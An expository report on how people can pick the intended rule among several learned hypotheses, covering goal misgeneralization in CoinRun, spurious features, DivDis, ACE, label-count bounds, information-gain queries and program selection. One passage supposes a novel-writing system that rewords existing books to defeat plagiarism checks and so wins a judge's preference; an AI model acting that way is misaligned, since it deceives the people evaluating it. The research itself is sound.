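# Human selection among learned hypotheses when their differences are hard to judge

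## Why several hypotheses can fit the same data

A machine learning system learns a rule from examples, and a set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule. The standard illustration is CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which an agent (the program that learns to play) starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. On those levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right" always earn the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

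The reward was correct and only ever came from the coin, but the training levels left open which of the two rules the agent would learn. One remedy is to learn several rules on purpose and let a person pick the one the designers intended. This is easy when the choice is between a coin and a wall. It is much harder when the rules differ in ways a person can't readily see or assess, and then it is no longer obvious that the person's choice can be trusted.

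A standard example in image classification is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) about a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can do well by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) documents this failure in real recognition systems, which easily found cows on alpine pastures but missed or misclassified cows on beaches and among waves.

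In this report, a *candidate* is one of several learned rules that fit the training data about equally well. It may be a classifier, a program, a *reward function* (a rule for scoring outcomes or behaviour, whose score an agent is trained to maximise) or a *policy* (a rule for choosing an agent's actions). The *intended hypothesis* is the candidate that generalises the way the people who set the task wanted. A *disputed case* is an input on which the candidates give different answers, such as a level with the coin in the middle or a photograph of a cow on sand. The *judge* is the person who chooses among the candidates.

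The grass is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label stands for. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. That definition depends on someone's expectations, and nothing in the photographs identifies the grass as background and the horns as part of the cow.

### The near-optimal set

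Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, put the tie between candidates into a formula:

F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

Here F is the set of all rules the system could learn, and L(f) is the risk of rule f, meaning its average error on data from the same source as the training set. F^ε is the set of rules that are near-optimal, within a small tolerance ε. If every cow in the source stands on grass and every camel on sand, the animal classifier and the background classifier both have zero risk, so both belong to F^ε even when ε = 0.

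More data of the same kind can't break this tie. If two classifiers each get at most a share ε of images wrong, they can disagree on at most 2ε of the images, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. At ε = 0.01, they disagree on average on at most twenty of a thousand new images. At ε = 0, they never disagree, however many images are added. Testing on held-out examples, the usual safeguard, fails for the same reason, since those examples come from the same source. For example, in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right. When the coin was moved, the agent could still end up jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

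When ε is above zero, the tie isn't perfect. If one cow in a hundred stands on sand, a large enough sample will show that the background classifier makes slightly more errors. But so small a gap has little effect on training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes the background as an easy signal that "barely hurts the loss". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents. In its example, a mouse is in a maze whose cheese usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" can stand in for "go to the cheese". If disputed levels make up no more than ε of training, then some policy comes within ε of the best possible average reward in training and still pursues the wrong goal after deployment. This is possible because the theorem scales total reward to lie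 between 0 and 1, so a policy that fails completely on one level in a hundred loses at most 0.01 on average. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not how often training will find it.

The number of disputed cases needed for training to favor the right hypothesis seems to vary a lot between tasks. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In their maze game, they placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as its cue until that region was quite large. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case, in which an agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it and could pick up shields for protection. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes,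 it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Its training had contained the information needed to separate the two goals, since apples earned reward and shields never did. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

Different data helps in all these cases. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest keeping data from different places apart instead of pooling them. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in green pastures and 90% in another's, a system trained on the pooled photographs may still rely on the background. Comparing the two sets shows that the link between cows and green varies while the link between cows and cow shapes stays the same. Their method looks for features whose relation to the label is stable in this way. It assumes that the spurious link varies between sets, so it can't help if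 every available source shows cows only on grass. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats this assumption as crucial and builds training sets with different strengths of spurious correlation to satisfy it.

### Why ordinary training hides the choice

Ordinary training returns one rule. The people who run it see a good score and no sign that other rules would have scored as well. Shah and colleagues note that which rule they get depends on the system's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some kinds of rule, and on chance, such as the random numbers that a network starts from. The best-known bias is towards simplicity. Armstrong and colleagues write that the system selects the simplest goal compatible with the data, and "go to the right" is apparently simpler for a network than "find the coin". Lee and colleagues argue that training a group of networks separately doesn't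 reveal the alternatives either, because each network has the same bias.

Simplicity doesn't fully explain which rule an agent learns, though. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape usually counted for more than colour. They also found that agents that first learned to pursue one object and then another kept some preference for the first object's features. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. So a person can't tell which candidate rule an agent has learned just by asking which one sounds simplest.

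The same thing happens without any rewards. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns, so the rules "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering" both fit all ten. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?", which is consistent with only the second rule.

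### Producing candidates, then choosing one

Lee and colleagues divide the work into two steps, the first of which produces varied candidates. They use a network with several *heads*, which are output layers on a shared body. Each head makes its own prediction and acts as one candidate. Training requires every head to fit the labelled photographs. It also aims to make the heads' predictions close to statistically independent on a second set of photographs, which are unlabelled and come from the setting where people will use the system. Disagreement alone would be a poor target, because a head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer would depend on exactly the same feature. When the predictions are nearly independent, one head can end up tracking the animal while another tracks the background.

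Choosing among the hypotheses afterwards is called *disambiguation*. In the cow-and-camel example, labeling a single picture of a cow in the desert is enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe the equivalent for CoinRun, where a person would look at one high-scoring image for each of two reward functions and say which shows success. The answer has to add information that the training labels lacked, and when a person answers, that information is their knowledge of what the task was for.

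Producing the candidates is largely an engineering problem. The choice depends on the judge, and four things have to be true for it to succeed:

1. The intended hypothesis is among the candidates.
2. The candidates differ on something that the judge can be shown.
3. The judge can tell which side of that difference is right.
4. The choice still holds on cases that the judge never saw.

Even a perfect judge can't select the intended hypothesis if it isn't among the options. If the only options are "go to the right" and "go to the wall", a person can answer every question correctly and still not get an agent that collects coins. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues raise this problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* when discussing "knows what it knows" learning, a method in which the system keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and asks a person whenever they disagree. The method's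 useful guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses is correct.

Telling two hypotheses apart can require specially built tests. "Go to the right" and "go to the wall" agree on every ordinary CoinRun level, because the wall stands at the right-hand end and stops the agent. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues had to build levels where the agent could pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times that it reached the wall, which favours "go to the right". Some hypotheses may agree on every case that anyone can construct before deployment, and a judge who sees only outputs cannot tell these apart.

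Lee and colleagues compare candidate rules only by their predictions on the unlabelled photographs, and treat any two that agree on all of them as one. A judge who works from those photographs therefore picks a group of rules that may make different predictions on other photographs. The agent trained to find the yellow line illustrates a similar problem. Because the line lay in random places during training, a judge could already have ruled out "go to a fixed spot", but would still have had to choose between colour and shape.

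When differences between hypotheses are hard to judge, most of the trouble comes at the remaining step, telling which hypothesis is right. Much of the technical work assumes that this can be done. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary find the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, which would bring disputed levels into training. They state that this assumes a reliable reward signal on those levels. A signal that comes from a person is only as reliable as that person's judgement, which can fail in several ways.

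The difference between two hypotheses may be subtle. Lee and colleagues cite a set of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung had a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. The two hypotheses give different answers for untreated patients, and to judge those cases a person has to find the collapsed lung without the drain as a clue, which most people couldn't do.

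The difference between hypotheses may also be high-dimensional, spread over so many cases that no single case shows it. Brown and Young tested each of their agents on 276 pairs of objects, with a hundred runs per pair, and recorded how often it reached each object first or reached neither. Two agents with the same final training goal can have different profiles across these pairs. A simpler summary, with one score for each of the 24 objects, predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. But a judge would still have to decide which 24 scores were intended, and someone who only wanted the agent to reach a red cross may have no preference between green diamonds and blue rings.

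Finally, the difference may be superhuman, meaning that a person can't judge it unaided. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns to write original novels from a large collection of human ones. Under one hypothesis, the system writes new books, and under another, it rewords an existing book enough to defeat a text search. A reader with both books side by side would see the copying at once, but a reader with only the new one would have to know which of all the novels ever written to compare it with. The system needn't be cleverer than its reader, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. If the reworded novels are also more enjoyable to read, a judge who can't detect the copying will systematically prefer the plagiarizing hypothesis, and more answers of the same kind won't correct the error.

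## Choosing by answers on cases where the candidates disagree

The most direct way to use a judge is to ask for the right answer on cases where the candidates disagree, then keep the candidate that matches the judge most often. Nobody has to inspect or understand the candidates. The judge only has to answer each case, for example by saying whether an animal standing on sand is a cow.

DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues set out in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, does this in four steps once it has trained the heads:

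1. Run every head on every unlabelled image x and add up the distances between their predictions, Σ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|, over all pairs of heads i and j.
2. Rank the images by this total and take the top m.
3. Get the correct label for each of those m images.
4. Keep the head with the highest accuracy on them.

With two heads, the total is largest when one is nearly certain of "cow" and the other is nearly certain of "camel". The top-ranked images are therefore those on which the heads confidently disagree, rather than those on which both are unsure. This is an advantage over ordinary active learning, in which a system picks the examples that people label, often those on which a single classifier is least certain. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, explain how that method fails. A classifier that has learned to treat a land background as the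 sign of a land bird will be confident, and mistaken, about a water bird on land. Because the classifier is confident, the system never selects that image for the label that would correct it. A second candidate that relies on the bird's shape would disagree with the first on that image.

The ranking is less suitable when there are many heads. If each of N heads outputs a firm yes or no, and k of them output yes, the number of disagreeing pairs is k(N − k), which is largest when the heads split evenly. With twenty heads, a ten-ten split gives 100 disagreeing pairs, while an image on which one head disagrees with all the others gives 19. If that head is the intended hypothesis, the images that would single it out rank low. DivDis also picks all m images before it receives any answers, so they may all test the same difference.

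### What DivDis achieved with dataset labels

Lee and colleagues used two heads and 16 labels by default, but sometimes far fewer labels were enough. In one task, each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In training, zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks, so either half of the image predicts the label. In the unlabelled images, digits and vehicles vary independently. One label, on the image the heads disagreed on most, was enough to pick the head that used the photograph. When the researchers chose images at random, they needed about 32 labels.

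They also used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and removed every training image in which the bird and the background didn't match. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, against 7.0% for ordinary training. Applying the same selection step to two separately trained networks gave only 36.0%. The labels were just as good in that test, so the difference came from the candidates.

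On this task and a similar one with photographs of celebrities, DivDis did better with four labelled images than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. DivDis needs fewer labels because it uses them only to choose between two classifiers it has already trained, whereas fine-tuning uses them to teach a classifier something new.

Results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, were uneven. On the standard version of the task, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, far below the 81.1% of a rival method called JTT. But JTT needed group labels to tune its settings. When tuned on average accuracy instead, it fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. In another version, where the label was wavy hair and the spurious feature was high cheekbones, DivDis reached 67.1%, below the 71.9% of ordinary training. Probably neither head was good enough. A better judge probably wouldn't have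 helped, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, every way of picking the best head leads to the same final performance.

They also tried the chest X-rays, where a classifier can detect a drain instead of a collapsed lung. They measured the chance that the classifier would score a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. For patients without a drain, this rose modestly, from 0.717 under ordinary training to 0.737. They had balanced the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which they could do only because someone had already noticed the drains.

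In all these experiments, the answers came from the datasets' own labels, which Lee and colleagues call ground-truth labels. They report no test in which a person judged the disputed images. This may not matter much for the birds, since many people could tell a duck from a sparrow on any background. But using stored labels for the X-rays skips the hardest part of the task, which is deciding whether the patient has the condition.

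In the digit task, the correct answer is a convention. The label follows the photograph because the experimenters decided that it should, and a person shown a zero beside a truck couldn't work that out from the image. One of the CelebA tasks had "attractive" as its label and smiling as its spurious feature. Two honest judges could easily disagree about an unsmiling face, and it isn't clear that either would be wrong. The experiments show that a few correct answers can pick out a good candidate, but they leave open how often a person would give correct answers. (Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing a head with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that affect a prediction.)

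### One answer in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun, with two reward functions as the candidates. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is proprietary, so the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not how it works. The results come from Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE.

The agent first moved through 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward information, and saved images from its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person would then choose between two images, one scoring highly under each function, which would supply one bit of information. The researchers trained an agent on the coin reward for another 100,000 steps and tested it on 50,000 levels. They also built a "prudent"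 agent, which maximises the average of the two reward functions and needs no answer from a person.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one bit of feedback | 71.70% |

The best agent gained 16.2 percentage points over random rightward movement, and the prudent agent gained 9.9 of those without human help. The person's answer therefore added about 6.3 points. If the person had picked the wrong image, the agent would presumably have done about as well as the ordinarily trained one, at 59%. On that assumption, asking gives a better average result than prudence as long as the person is right more than half the time.

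That is a very low bar when the choice is between a coin and a wall. It would matter more if the images were hard to read, since the prudent agent's score doesn't depend on the judge. But averaging the rewards only makes sense when one course of action can score reasonably well on both, which isn't possible for a classifier that has to call an animal either a cow or a camel.

The paper says the agent could ask a person to choose, but reports no study in which people did so. The same is true of an earlier demonstration by the company. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old and probably untrue story about an army's tank detector. They trained a classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and it learned to detect brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier. They write that the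 two images on which the classifiers differed most were enough to tell them apart, and that the second classifier was clearly correct. This seems plausible for tanks, which most people can recognise. But the post gives no technical details, and its writers already knew which answer they wanted.

### Later tests of the method

Later work has mostly examined the candidates rather than the judge. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which is unlike the training data. They assumed an oracle that always picks the best available candidate, so their figures, some of which are low, are upper limits on what any judge could achieve with those candidates.

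Accuracy depended heavily on the composition of the unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the spurious feature was unrelated to the true label in those data, as when half the zeros come with cars and half with trucks. D-BAT, which trains its second candidate to disagree with the first everywhere, worked best when the spurious feature always indicated the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points when the data departed from these ideal mixtures. Someone who doesn't yet know what the spurious feature is can't check whether the data have the right mixture.

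Accuracy also fell by up to 20 points when Benoit and colleagues replaced the best combination of network design and pretraining with the second best. With the second-best combination on the altered Waterbirds task, the better of two DivDis heads had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4%. Adding heads did not help, since the figure was 48.4% with five heads and performance dropped with much larger numbers, such as 64. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large set of candidates can disagree with one another on at least half of the test cases without any doing better than chance.

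A follow-up by DivDis's first author, *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), keeps all the heads and gives each one a weight. After a few labelled examples, head k has a weight proportional to exp(−E_k), where E_k is the number of examples it got wrong. Each additional error cuts a head's weight to about 37% of what it would have been. Lee and colleagues attached 100 heads to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them, and tested them on RewardBench, a suite of preference datasets.

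On one model with two billion parameters, plain averaging of the heads gave 87.1% accuracy. With one labelled example per dataset, accuracy fell to 86.5%, but it rose to 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. On a larger model and another small one, even one label per dataset improved accuracy slightly. The best single head scored 91.8% on the first model, but Lee, Williams and colleagues could identify it only by using the test set.

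Picking disputed examples made much less difference here than in DivDis. With one label, a rule that favoured disagreement between heads gave 84.3%, against 85.3% for a random example and 84.4% for no label. With 40 labels, the same rule beat random choice by less than 0.2 points. One likely reason is that a hundred heads differ by degrees, so no single example separates good heads from bad ones as cleanly as an image of a zero beside a truck did in DivDis. Another possibility is that people's preferences are least clear on the disputed examples in preference data.

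Lee, Williams and colleagues found that counting errors worked better than a common alternative, cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy sets no limit on the penalty for a confident answer that contradicts the label, so one mislabelled example can nearly eliminate a good head. On one dataset, ten labels gave 71.3% accuracy with error counts and 62.3% with cross-entropy. Reweighting the heads brought no gain on four real-world datasets with other kinds of shift, and the researchers suspect that none of their heads covered the needed behaviour. All of their labels came from existing datasets.

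To reduce the number of labels needed, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, choose the best of many ready-made classifiers by updating a probability for each one after every label. In tests on 26 benchmark tasks, they report reducing labelling effort by 70% or more compared with the best earlier method. With fewer labels, however, each one has more influence on the choice.

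### How many answers are enough

What happens when the judge makes mistakes can be worked out for a simple case. Take two candidates and m disputed cases, each with two possible answers, and suppose the intended hypothesis is right on all of them. The judge gives the right answer with probability p, independently each time, and the candidate that matches more answers wins. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent events, gives a limit for any p above one half:

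P(wrong candidate wins) ≤ exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

This limit is at most 1% when m is at least ln(100) / (2(p − ½)²). That is 15 labels for a judge who is right 90% of the time, 231 at 60%, and 5,757 at 52%. The number is inversely proportional to the square of the judge's advantage over guessing, so halving the advantage quadruples the labels needed. The inequality overestimates how many are needed, and an exact calculation gives five labels at 90% and roughly 130 at 60%, but the number grows in a similar way as the advantage shrinks.

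DivDis's default of 16 labels is plenty for a good judge. If each label has only a 60% chance of being correct (p = 0.6), 16 labels would lead to the wrong candidate about 21% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. At p = 0.52, they would do so about 44% of the time, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

Adding candidates only slightly increases the number of labelled cases needed. With N candidates, the chance that at least one of the N − 1 rivals scores at least as well as the intended hypothesis is at most (N − 1) exp(−2m(p − ½)²), where m is the number of labelled cases that separate the intended hypothesis from each rival. The table gives the m needed for a 1% limit.

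| Judge's accuracy p | 2 candidates | 20 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 24 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 37 | 61 | 93 |
| 0.6 | 231 | 378 | 576 |
| 0.52 | 5,757 | 9,438 | 14,390 |

Going from two candidates to a thousand multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.5, while a drop in accuracy from 90% to 60% multiplies it by about 16. However, one case rarely separates the intended hypothesis from every rival. If each case splits the candidates evenly, about half the cases count against any given rival, and the total number of labels is roughly double the number in the table. If every rival differs from the intended hypothesis only on its own small set of cases, the total can be up to N − 1 times the number in the table.

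Lee and colleagues give a similar formula in an appendix, for labels on randomly chosen images. Let Δ be the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best, and δ the acceptable chance of picking the wrong head. The number of labels that suffices is

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

If one of two heads is always right and the other is right half the time, Δ is 0.5, and 48 labels are enough for 99% confidence. If their error rates differ by only 0.1, the same confidence takes 1,199 labels. But choosing the worse head then lowers accuracy by only ten points on average, so the extra labels may not be worth having unless the few cases on which the heads differ are the ones that matter most, as untreated patients are in the X-ray example.

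This formula doesn't cover DivDis's usual procedure, because the most disputed images aren't a random sample. A head could do better on the 16 most extreme disagreements and still be worse on the rest. The formula also assumes correct labels. If the judge labels each image correctly with probability p, the measured difference between two heads shrinks from Δ to (2p − 1)Δ. At p = 0.6 this is a fifth of the true difference, so the judge has to label 1,199 images instead of 48, about 25 times as many.

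Independence is also a strong assumption, especially when the most disputed images resemble one another. Suppose 230 images come in 23 batches of ten, and a judge who is right 60% of the time gets each batch either all right or all wrong. The 230 answers then provide only as much information as 23 independent ones, and the wrong candidate wins about 16% of the time.

All of this requires p to be above one half. If p is 0.4, the intended hypothesis wins 40% of the time with one label, about 25% with eleven, only about 2% with 101, and less than one time in a billion with 1,001. More labels make the wrong candidate more likely to win, and its clear margin makes the result look more certain. p can fall below one half when the same feature misleads both the judge and the wrong candidate.

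A judge with a good overall record can still be in this position. If 50 of 1,000 images are disputed, a judge who correctly labels all 950 undisputed images and 20 of the disputed ones is right 97% of the time. But p is only 0.4 on the disputed images, which decide between the candidates, and an ordinary check of the judge's accuracy would not reveal this.

There is little evidence about p for real people on cases an algorithm has selected. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) notes that researchers have rarely studied label errors in active learning, and that some of those who have assume a perfect labeller or a clean set of labels to check against. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) likewise finds a lack of studies that combine error-prone annotators with deep networks.

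p may be lower on selected cases than on ordinary ones. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) observes that the examples active learning tends to pick usually have more label errors, and it models a labeller's error rate as depending partly on how uncertain the system is about the example. DivDis looks for confident disagreement instead of uncertainty, so the pattern may not fully apply. The study is also only indirect evidence about people, because a model generated most of the labels the algorithm requested, although real crowd workers' behaviour informed the error model.

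## Asking questions that a person can answer

How often a judge is right depends partly on the question. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner would like it to reach for a plate. At first, all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely. To rule out as many candidates as possible, the robot offers a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, since a reliable answer would eliminate half of the range. But the owner can't see the difference between the two speeds, so the answer is close to a coin toss.

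The cases on which the candidates disagree most are likely to be hard for people to judge. The candidates agree on ordinary cases, so the disputed cases tend to be unusual, and people have the least practice with unusual cases. When the candidates differ by degree, as they do over speed, the question that splits them evenly can offer two options that look almost the same.

### Information gain

*Information gain* takes account of both the candidates and the judge. It is the expected drop, in bits, in uncertainty about which candidate is intended after one answer:

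information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer | candidate)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is when the intended hypothesis is unknown. The second measures the unpredictability that would remain if the intended hypothesis were known, which comes from the judge. A good question has a large first term and a small second term.

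When two equally likely candidates give opposite answers and the judge is right with probability p, the judge's answer is equally likely to go either way, so the first term is 1 bit. The second term is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For a judge who is right 55% of the time, this is about 0.993 bits, so the answer yields only 0.007 bits. For a judge who is right 95% of the time, it is about 0.29 bits, so the answer yields about 0.71. The candidates disagree completely in both cases, but the more accurate judge's answer gives about a hundred times as much information.

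Information gain can also be higher for a question on which few candidates differ from the rest. Suppose there are twenty equally likely candidates. A question that splits them ten to ten yields about 0.03 bits if the judge is right 60% of the time. A question that separates one candidate from the other nineteen yields about 0.17 bits if the judge is right 95% of the time. Ranking by disagreement would put the ten-ten question far ahead, even though it yields less than a fifth as much information.

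Bıyık and colleagues compare information gain with volume removal, a popular method that chooses questions to rule out as many reward functions as possible. Volume removal gives its highest score to a question whose possible answers are equally likely overall. That can happen because half of the candidate reward functions favour each option, or because the judge would be guessing whichever candidate was intended. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible volume removal score. Its information gain is zero, because the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty whether or not the intended reward function is known.

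Calculating the second term requires a model of how people choose. Bıyık and colleagues use a standard one, in which R is the reward that the person's own reward function gives to an option:

P(person picks A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Under this model, a person picks the better option 55% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2, and 95% of the time when they differ by 2.9. For the plate, suppose the reward falls by one for each metre per second by which the robot's speed differs from the owner's ideal. The rewards for 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second then differ by at most 0.2, and a choice between them yields about 0.007 bits. A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second divides the candidates at the same point but yields about 0.76 bits, because most owners would find one of those speeds clearly better.

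Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods on 15 people in two simulations, one of a car and one of a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and on 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, in random order, about which of two movements they preferred. Each method had chosen half of the questions. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the two simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart with these questions, and they tended to prefer the final movement the robot learned from them.

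These results show that people found the questions easier and liked the resulting behaviour. They don't show how many answers were right, because the aim was to learn each person's own preferences, which have no answer key. The researchers counted wrong answers only for simulated users, whose mistakes followed the same kind of formula that the method used to choose its questions. They acknowledge that the approach works only as well as its model of the person. If the model predicts that someone will be right 95% of the time on a question, but they are right only 40% of the time, the method will treat their answers as strong evidence even though most of them favour the wrong candidate.

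To avoid bad questions, the method also includes an "About Equal" option, which reduced wrong answers from simulated users. It can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example for the time it takes, and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. In one simulation, the researchers set the penalty to favour pairs that differ mainly in a single feature, reasoning that people may find such pairs easier to interpret.

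### Telling the judge what to compare

A more direct approach is to tell the judge which feature to look at. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, tried this with a simulated robot arm that learns to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The arm first learns from demonstrations, but people who demonstrate a task with several goals tend to neglect some of them. The demonstrations might show clearly how far to stay from a laptop but give little information about how far to stay from a person. An earlier method by the same researchers sorts the features into those the demonstrations covered well, those they covered poorly, and those irrelevant to the task.

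Merker and colleagues use this sorting in two ways. The first is an "informed prior", a starting estimate of the reward function that keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-covered features, assumes nothing about the poorly covered ones, and gives the irrelevant ones a weight near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the poorly covered features, so choosing questions by information gain picks pairs of movements that differ in those features. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes the usual alternative, which starts from the demonstrations as they are and may use its early questions to correct false impressions that the demonstrations left. The second use is a short message to the person, with the name of the poorly covered feature and a request to focus on it.

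Their study had 12 participants and a two-by-two design, with or without the informed prior and with or without the message. Each participant answered ten questions on each of two tasks in each of the four combinations, for eighty questions in total. The demonstrations had neglected the distance to the laptop in one task and the distance to the person in the other. The researchers then used the true reward function to score the movements that ranked highest under the learned one.

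The informed prior and the message each improved this score significantly (p < 0.001 for both). Either one alone was better than neither, and there was no detectable difference between the two. Using both improved the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The message also made the questions feel easier and lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The informed prior had no significant overall effect on ease or workload, so a person's answers can apparently become more useful without the questions feeling any different.

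But the researchers had told participants the true objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. They repeated these before each condition, and showed three examples of good movements. The system also had the correct sorting of the features instead of an estimate. The study shows that people can apply known goals to a pair of movements, given some guidance about where to look. It doesn't test whether they could work out the intended goals themselves, or what would happen if the message named the wrong feature.

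Narrow attention could also hurt learning in the simulations, where the judge considered only the features that the message named. Adding the message to the standard method made learning level off below what the standard method achieved alone. With the informed prior and one neglected feature, the score peaked after a few questions and then fell. The answers contained no information about how to balance the named feature against the others. Because the method limits the total size of the weights, a growing weight on distance to the person shrank all the other weights.

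Some participants noticed the same problem. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the judge's attention as each feature becomes clear, but they haven't tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions midway would confuse people.

### Changing the scene

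Both methods draw their questions from a fixed set of movements, which may not contain a clear contrast. In Merker and colleagues' kitchen setup with a real robot arm, few of the stored movements kept a knife away from both the stove and the cat, so few comparisons could teach the robot to balance the two risks.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new movements instead. It samples varied reward functions that are still plausible, works out a good movement for each, and picks the pair of movements with the highest information gain. It also changes the scene to make the contrast more informative, for example by moving objects around a table or replacing grass with gravel on a map. If every route on a map crosses asphalt, the robot can't learn much from a person's choices about whether they want it to avoid asphalt.

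In a test of CRED, 25 people answered six questions per task for each method. In one task, a robot arm had to carry coffee without passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. One comparison method used random movements in random scenes, and the other used a policy trained on the average of the plausible reward functions. The table gives median results, with accuracy measured as the correlation between the learned and true reward functions.

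| Method | Accuracy, tabletop | Accuracy, navigation | Ease of choosing (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random movements in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Policy from the average reward function | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with random movements in the tabletop task. As in the coffee study, the researchers told participants what to prefer, so a low score reflects uninformative questions or misread movements more than their doubt about the goal.

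The random method had kept up with CRED in the navigation simulations but fell behind when people answered the questions. Its routes didn't have to reach the destination, which gave them more variety but, according to Tung and colleagues, made them harder for people to interpret. The standard choice model couldn't have predicted this, because it assumes that a large difference in reward is easy to recognise, however strange the two routes look.

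### Choosing among programs that the judge can't read

People who don't program can't compare two programs by looking at the code, so Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, show them what the programs return. Their system, APEL, starts from a request in English, such as one for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. Codex, a language model, then writes candidate programs in SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

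One of the candidates in this example lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, and returns the names that appear on both lists. The mistake is hard to spot in the code, even for an expert. APEL can expose it with a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The faulty program returns "Alice", although neither Alice owns both a cat and a dog. This works because the judge only has to answer the English request, using a database small enough to read at a glance, rather than assess the program.

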